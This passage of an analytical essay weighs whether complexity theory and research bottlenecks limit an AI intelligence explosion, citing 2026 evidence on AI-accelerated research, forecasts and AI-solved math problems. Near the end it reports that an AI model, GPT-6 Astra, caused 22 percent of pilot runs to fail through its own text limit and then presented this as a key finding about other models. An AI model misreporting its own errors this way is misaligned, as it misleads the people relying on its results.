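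He also expects bottlenecks. If machines can speed up only 90 percent of a process, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. A hundredfold gain would require speeding up 99 percent of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating progress that lets a given amount of computing do more research from progress that shrinks the share of tasks only people can do. The second kind matters most when every task is necessary.

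Finally, rapid growth may not last. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated the world's accelerating population growth to infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that population will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

In 2022 he challenged believers in the singularity to name a plausible measure of machine intelligence that rises exponentially, and said nobody had. The research group METR has since proposed one: how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI can complete. This measure has grown exponentially for years, though it covers a narrow range of work. His point about sustained growth still holds, because a short record can't show how long a trend will last.

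### Returns to research

Thorstad's fishing argument shows that ideas get harder to find, but not that they get harder fast enough to stop the loop. Whether they do depends on the returns to research, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1, because doubling the researchers then yields more than one further doubling of efficiency, and slows down if they are below 1. This threshold is the same as r = 1, although the returns and r generally differ at other values.

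By this measure, Moore's law is weak support for Thorstad's argument. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity fell eighteen-fold while growth stayed steady, research effort must have risen about eighteen-fold, or roughly four doublings. Chip research therefore had returns of about 5, meaning that each doubling of effort produced about five doublings in transistor count. That is far above the threshold, even though new ideas became much harder to find.

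Naam used the chipmaker Intel to argue against runaway self-improvement. Intel has tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores working on better processors, yet its doubling time stayed roughly constant. But people still did much of the research, and a faster chip doesn't produce more engineers. If AI systems did all the work, faster chips would increase the labor available for research.

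Whether AI software has returns above 1 is much less certain. In the summary of Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson concluded that these returns could be high enough for AI to overcome diminishing returns once it has automated AI research. They relied heavily on statistical estimates that other researchers published in 2024. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden added the factors that determine the explosion's size, such as how far software is from its limits and how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel.

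*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the returns to research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In the data it collects, total staff at the leading companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold. If salaries are a third of research costs and computing is the rest, research effort has grown about threefold a year. The returns then depend on which estimate of software progress is right.

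| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied returns to research |
|---|---|
| 1.5× (small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5× (largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3× | 1.0 |
| 3.5× | 1.1 |
| 10× | 2.1 |

The published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the data are compatible with both runaway improvement and a gradual slowdown. The data are also crude. Total staff counts include salespeople, and companies don't publish how much computing they use to run AI systems as researchers.

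Cunningham and colleagues also made a more direct calculation using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. In their model, progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the increase has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. In Yudkowsky's terms, k was roughly 0.6. They stress that the data and the model are very uncertain.

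### Can thinking replace computing power?

The table gives returns to research effort, which includes computing. If only software improves, the number of AI researchers grows but the number of chips for experiments stays the same. A shortage of computing power for experiments can then limit research speed even when there are plenty of AI researchers. This limit is called the compute bottleneck.

How tight the bottleneck is depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Suppose thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, and thinking then grows a millionfold while the computing for experiments stays fixed.

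| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 250,000 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that progress would speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the bottleneck eventually stops mattering, and whether there is an explosion again depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

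One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, they probably found it a good substitute for researchers. The estimated elasticity was about 2.6.

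The answer changed completely under the assumption that experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest models. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the cost of each such experiment rose even faster than salaries. The estimate then became −0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking gains nothing without extra experiments.

Both results come from the same 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong wouldn't matter if the true ratio had been constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

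The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computing that experiments need, so research could keep speeding up. Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms help training runs just as much, so the number of experiments researchers can run at the scale of the largest model doesn't increase. The first argument therefore works only if small experiments are informative enough. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review from September 2026, calls the evidence on computing mixed for the same reason.

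### AI research in 2026

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company from August to October 2026, and METR published its findings in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They found that progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as the earlier trend, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

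METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping its competitors. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

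Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be for overall progress to double:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training computing. If only software speeds up, it has to advance perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Software research itself needs both thinking and experiments. If the two matter about equally and the elasticity is 1, thinking has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
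3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the speedup may have to be about 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. The agreement is striking but fairly weak evidence, since step 2 assumes the number that Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine. Self-reports are also unreliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI tools made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR reported in February that many developers now refuse to take part in controlled trials because they don't want to work without AI, so the trials probably underestimate the benefit.

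If METR is right about the cause, the strictest form of the compute bottleneck is wrong, at least for now. In that form the elasticity is zero, and faster thinking would have gained Anthropic almost nothing. A milder bottleneck could still appear later, when there is more thinking per experiment.

A doubled pace is not yet runaway self-improvement, though. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if it would continue without more staff or chips, and Anthropic has been adding both quickly. A single improvement in method can also speed up progress for a while. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The switch to these models could be a one-time gain.

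### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

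Their date for the AI researcher comes from several methods:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
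| Keep only those runs of their own simulation that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates agree more closely than the evidence justifies, because most of the methods use evidence from the same company and the same few months. The first three methods extend a trend, so they can't show whether returns to research will stay high enough for the trend to continue. The simulation includes the feedback loop, but in August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion. They were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but the model's recent failure makes it weak support for a date only months away.

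In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that replaces a company's human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little and said that better evidence had made the group somewhat more confident.

Older surveys of AI researchers gave much later dates. Thorstad cites a survey published in 2016 in which the median respondent gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. In another survey from the same year, the median respondent gave only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level machines.

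The age of the surveys explains much of the gap, because both came out about ten years before METR's findings. Different definitions don't explain it, since reaching the human level is, if anything, easier than beating top experts at virtually everything. The rest of the gap probably reflects how much weight people give to a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen run without growing inputs. Lifland and colleagues treat that loop as the default, while a forecaster who starts from the usual pace of technological change would need more than one year of data from one company to expect it.

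### What complexity theory adds to the measurements

Felten described the returns to machine design as a question in complexity theory, which offers a reason why returns might fall. If finding the next improvement means searching through combinations, each equal gain could require several times as much work as the last. Exponential growth in research effort would then bring only linear gains in intelligence, as in the doubling task described earlier.

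Complexity theory can also limit how much particular parts of an AI system can improve. OpenAI's proof about the matrix multiplication exponent is one example. Cunningham and colleagues explain how such a limit can turn an explosion into a temporary growth spurt. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing, and AI reduces one of them to almost none, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. All further progress then depends on the other process. Likewise, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double its efficiency on that chip.

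None of this gives the value of the returns. The measured figures already reflect the hardness researchers have encountered, whether or not anyone has proved a theorem about it. Hardness theorems describe what happens as a problem grows without limit, while the forecasts above concern the next few doublings.

Exponential difficulty can be almost invisible at first. Suppose the total work needed to reach intelligence I grows as 1.01^I, starting from I = 1. If past work carries over and research effort rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is nearly exponential at first. After a tenfold rise in intelligence, the percentage growth rate has fallen by only about 9 percent. After a hundredfold rise it has fallen by 63 percent, and after a thousandfold rise it is about 20,000 times lower than at the start. Measurements as noisy as METR's would miss the early decline, and a proof that the difficulty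 is exponential wouldn't establish whether the base is 1.01 or 2.

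## Must a machine solve hard problems exactly to transform the world?

Machines could still change the world a great deal even if hard problems stay hard and self-improvement levels off. The complexity objection also depends on the claim that an agent can't have a large effect unless it can solve hard problems efficiently, but people have remade much of the planet without that ability.

### The argument as a chain of premises

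In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern reconstructed the whole argument, starting from Naam's posts and a similar passage by Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft. It runs roughly like this:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent has to perform belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
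3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore make little difference.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. Intelligent machines will therefore have only small effects on the world.

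Gwern accepts the logic but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false, and rejects the seventh. The first two are doubtful because, as described earlier, real inputs are often easier than the worst case and a nearly perfect answer is often good enough. The others concern how much an advantage is worth, which complexity theory doesn't measure.

### Ahead of people, short of perfect

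Premise 3 is about how well an agent performs relative to its rivals, whereas complexity theory describes how much harder a problem gets as its size increases. By design, the theory leaves out constant factors, the fixed multiples by which one machine or program is faster than another, so two agents can face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently.

On the doubling task described earlier, a person who carries out one step per second can handle ten items in 17 minutes. A computer that runs a billion steps per second can handle about forty in the same time, which is a substantial lead even though both face exponential growth.

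The reply is weaker when the comparison is between two machines. Gwern argues that careful programming and specialized chips can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude, enough to double the size of the input or even multiply it by ten. That is right if the work grows as n² or n³, but the doubling task takes about a trillion times as much work for eighty items as for forty. Premise 3 may well be true of rival AI systems on tasks like that, even though it is false of a machine and a person.

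In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson argues more generally that if P ≠ NP, the limit applies to brains as much as to computers, so it doesn't protect people. To defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people inherited from evolution, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Even if a theorem showed that nobody could find the best possible strategy for a company or an army, we couldn't tell from it whose strategy was better.

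A related argument holds that people and computers can in principle compute the same things, so a machine could never understand anything that a person couldn't. Gwern replies that an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years might understand human civilization in the same sense. But ants don't have those resources, and people don't have unlimited time and paper either.

### What a small advantage is worth

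Small differences in performance can bring large rewards when rivals are close together. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. Gwern also gives the example of a shipping company whose profits are only a few percent of its revenue. If it spends $96 for every $100 it takes in, cutting its costs by 1 percent raises its profit by almost a quarter, from $4 to $4.96.

But greater intelligence helps only where there is room for improvement. In an hour, Helsgaun's program found a tour of the Korean bars within 0.09 percent of the shortest, so even a much cleverer machine could not have shortened it by more than that. Such a machine would have to save the company money in other ways, such as by predicting demand or moving its warehouses. Premise 4 is therefore false in close contests, but roughly true of tasks that existing heuristics already perform almost perfectly.

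Chess shows how a moderate advantage grows through repetition, which is Gwern's objection to premise 5. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and in 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358. The standard formula for Komodo's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) = 0.94.

If Komodo won 94 percent of the games and lost the rest, it would win a five-game match 99.8 percent of the time, losing about one match in 500. The arithmetic is right. Smaller advantages also grow, but they need more games:

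| Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning a 5-game match | Chance of winning a 101-game match |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 98% |
| 75% | 90% | Over 99.99% |
| 94% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |

The table ignores draws, which count as half a win and make the example stronger. An expected score of 94 percent could also mean that Komodo wins 88 percent of the games and draws the other 12 percent. It would then fail to win a five-game match only if all five games were draws, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

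The assumption that the games are independent is more doubtful, because a person who finds a weakness can use it again. In 2023 the amateur Go player Kellin Pelrine beat one of the strongest Go programs in 14 of 15 games, using a trick that another program had discovered. A machine's average score against ordinary opponents can be a poor guide to how it would do against someone looking for its weaknesses.

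Outside games, small advantages can also compound, although this can take a long time. An investor who earns 8 percent a year multiplies the original sum by about 47 in fifty years, and one who earns 7 percent multiplies it by about 29. The first ends up 59 percent richer, a good but not overwhelming lead. A machine might gain a lead like this much sooner if it can reinvest its gains every day instead of every year.

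Errors also compound over long tasks. If a project has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time succeeds in only 0.6 percent of its attempts. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 37 percent, about sixty times as often. Reliability is therefore extremely valuable, and a brilliant AI system that is slightly less reliable than a person at each step could complete far fewer long projects.

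### Many copies of an ordinary mind

Premise 7 relies on many small effects adding up to a small total effect. Gwern's counterexample is a computer emulation of a human brain. It would be no better than the original person at any hard problem, but a society that could run billions of such minds would be very different from today's.

Premise 7 looks like the weakest premise, because a large supply of cheap, competent workers would matter even if none of them were superhuman. Copies of one program would share the same blind spots, though. The trick that beat one Go program would beat a thousand copies of it, but it would probably not fool every one of a thousand human players.

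### Where complexity is still a good guide

Gwern goes too far in concluding that complexity classes "offer little guidance" about what people or machines can do. A task that takes n log n steps, such as sorting, almost always needs little computation. If every known method takes exponential time even to find approximate answers on typical inputs, the task will probably continue to need a lot of computation unless somebody finds structure to exploit.

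Designers can also use complexity theory to rule out approaches. A machine that checked every combination of 1,000 yes-or-no facts before making a decision would have to go through 2^1000 cases, which no chip will ever make practical. Designers have to use approximations instead, and these sometimes fail.

No machine can plan very far ahead by brute force either, because the number of possible plans multiplies with every step, as it does in chess. Measurement error limits prediction in a similar way, regardless of computing power. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere 1,000 times more precisely extends a useful forecast by about twenty days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only twenty more.

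An agent can partly make up for poor foresight by intervening. For example, a ship's captain who can correct the course every hour doesn't need to know next week's winds. *Complexity no Bar to AI* includes the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of a lecture in which von Neumann proposed to predict the stable processes in the weather and control the unstable ones. However, nobody has learned to control the weather. Correcting mistakes quickly is also little help when the first one is irreversible.

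### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Myhrvold used mathematics as his example of work that would always be too hard for computers. Because some mathematical problems are provably intractable, he wrote, people who can push that boundary forward "need never fear for lack of work", at least for now. Gwern pointed out that Myhrvold had cited Go as a game machines had mastered, although Go generalized to boards of any size is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

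Mathematical research in 2026 provided a more direct test. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is NP-complete, if n counts toward the size of the input. Unless P = NP, no method can find every short proof in polynomial time. Yet in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

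An older study gives a rough idea of the normal pace. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found a half-life of about 100 years for conjectures on a list from Wikipedia, last updated in 2020. At that rate, about one problem on a list of 100 would be resolved every seventeen months, so 32 in six months is about ninety times as fast. The two lists differ, and people may be more likely to remember conjectures that stayed open for a long time, but neither issue comes close to explaining a factor of ninety.

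AI systems don't appear to have mostly searched for counterexamples, even though a single exception disproves a general claim and a computer can test candidates very quickly. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had obtained over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share, 21 percent, in OpenAI's October release.

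The successes were also cheap. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372. Even if every failure cost as much as a success, each result would have cost about $1,100 to $11,000.

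The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 percent. If each attempt took three hours, one copy of the model would have needed about sixteen months to attempt all 4,000 problems, while 4,000 copies could have finished in an afternoon. This illustrates Gwern's point about numbers. A mathematician who solved 9 percent of the famous problems he tried would be the greatest of his generation, but unlike the model, he could not be copied.

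### Why typical problems are easier than the worst ones

Proofs that people care about tend to reuse a limited stock of methods. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), from the website Proofs and Prompts, includes a response by the mathematician Roman Sauer, whose favorite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found that OpenAI's model had used the trick, and two papers based on it, to solve two problems that "could not be farther apart". Combining known tricks leaves far fewer possibilities to search than trying every string of symbols.

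Mathematicians also choose which problems to work on. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) notes that anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as finding a digit of pi too far along for anyone to calculate. Given known techniques, most of these problems are too easy or too hard to teach anyone anything. He compares the supply of good problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean, and worries that AI is using up a supply that doesn't renew itself. Famous open problems are therefore a very selective sample of mathematics, and many are questions that people had reason to hope their methods could eventually answer.

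One statement outside that sample is the claim that one of the two secret prime factors of a particular 617-digit RSA number ends in 3. If the claim is true, the prime itself is a proof that fits on a few lines, but nobody has published a practical way to find it. A proof can therefore be very hard to find even when it is short.

The AI results therefore refute Myhrvold's inference, but the theorems behind it still hold. The existence of intractable problems doesn't imply that the problems mathematicians choose to work on are intractable. The model failed on about 90 percent of the problems it tried, and we can't tell from its failures whether those problems have short proofs. Its successes don't remove worst-case hardness either, and several of them are new proofs of it, including the one for the Unique Games Conjecture.

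Difficulty also varied more than the three-hour average suggests. The October release included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which OpenAI disclosed had not come from its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that this proof needed far more computing.

Solving open problems isn't yet the same as changing the world. Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for some of them, but almost nobody understood the proofs yet. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without AI. For now, people's ability to understand the results may matter more than the machine's ability to produce them, unless people leave the applications to machines too.

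### Work without an answer key

In mathematics, a machine can use a proof checker such as Lean to find out for certain whether it has succeeded. Few other jobs have such a check, and AI systems do much worse when success is a matter of judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do themselves. No model met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

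*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. Astra allowed those models so little text that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. It then mistakenly presented this as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own limit had caused the failures. In another task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

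Setting a sensible text limit isn't hard in the complexity theorist's sense, because it takes only a moment's thought and no search. Complexity is therefore a poor guide to both what current AI systems can do and what they get wrong. They can prove theorems that people had failed to prove for a century and then misread a failed experiment.

The two leading models of the October round met an average of 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to a person's work. Hong and colleagues warn that this still counts as failing the task, because somebody has to find and fix every error. They suggest this could be why AI has had less economic impact than people would expect from its test scores. Companies may gain little as a model improves from 65 to 95 percent, then hand over the task entirely once it reaches 100.

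Epoch AI's staff already partly automate basic chart-making, which was dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65 percent, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's models improved a lot in a few weeks, while OpenAI's did not improve. Two Claude models also matched a contractor, though not an employee, at analyzing a data center.

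The Remote Labor Index, a broader test, measures how often an AI agent's work on a real freelance project, such as an architectural drawing or an animation, is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also reports progress, with the newest models completing substantially more projects to that standard than earlier ones. AI's current weakness at open-ended work therefore may not last.

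### How fast people and organizations can change

Other limits would apply even to a machine that did everything well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think the speed of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what the machines can do.

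Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials take years, because of regulations and because researchers need to see whether a drug harms anyone. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, a machine that found drugs instantly would cut the total only from twelve years to eight. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want to know whether simulations could replace some of the tests and whether regulators could work differently. They criticize both the people who ignore these bottlenecks and the people who want to preserve them.

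In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call the coming singularity a myth from 1990s science fiction and suggest that the real one began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. They think the future will come out of a collision between imperfect technologies and imperfect societies, and that nobody can predict the result. Their comparison counts against the complexity objection, because steam engines transformed the world without solving NP-hard problems. It also counts against Vinge, because that transformation took generations.

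The argument from institutions is strongest where a new technology needs many people's consent, as in medicine. It is much weaker inside an AI company, which can adopt a better training method without asking a regulator or waiting for patients to recover. For AI companies, Kapoor and colleagues rely instead on evidence of how well AI performs. They see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

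This is compatible with METR's finding that AI has sped up research at Anthropic, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. The rejected papers are evidence that in 2026 people still had to choose the questions and judge the answers. Unlike the length of a clinical trial, this need for people comes from the machines' limited abilities, so better models could remove it without any institution having to change.
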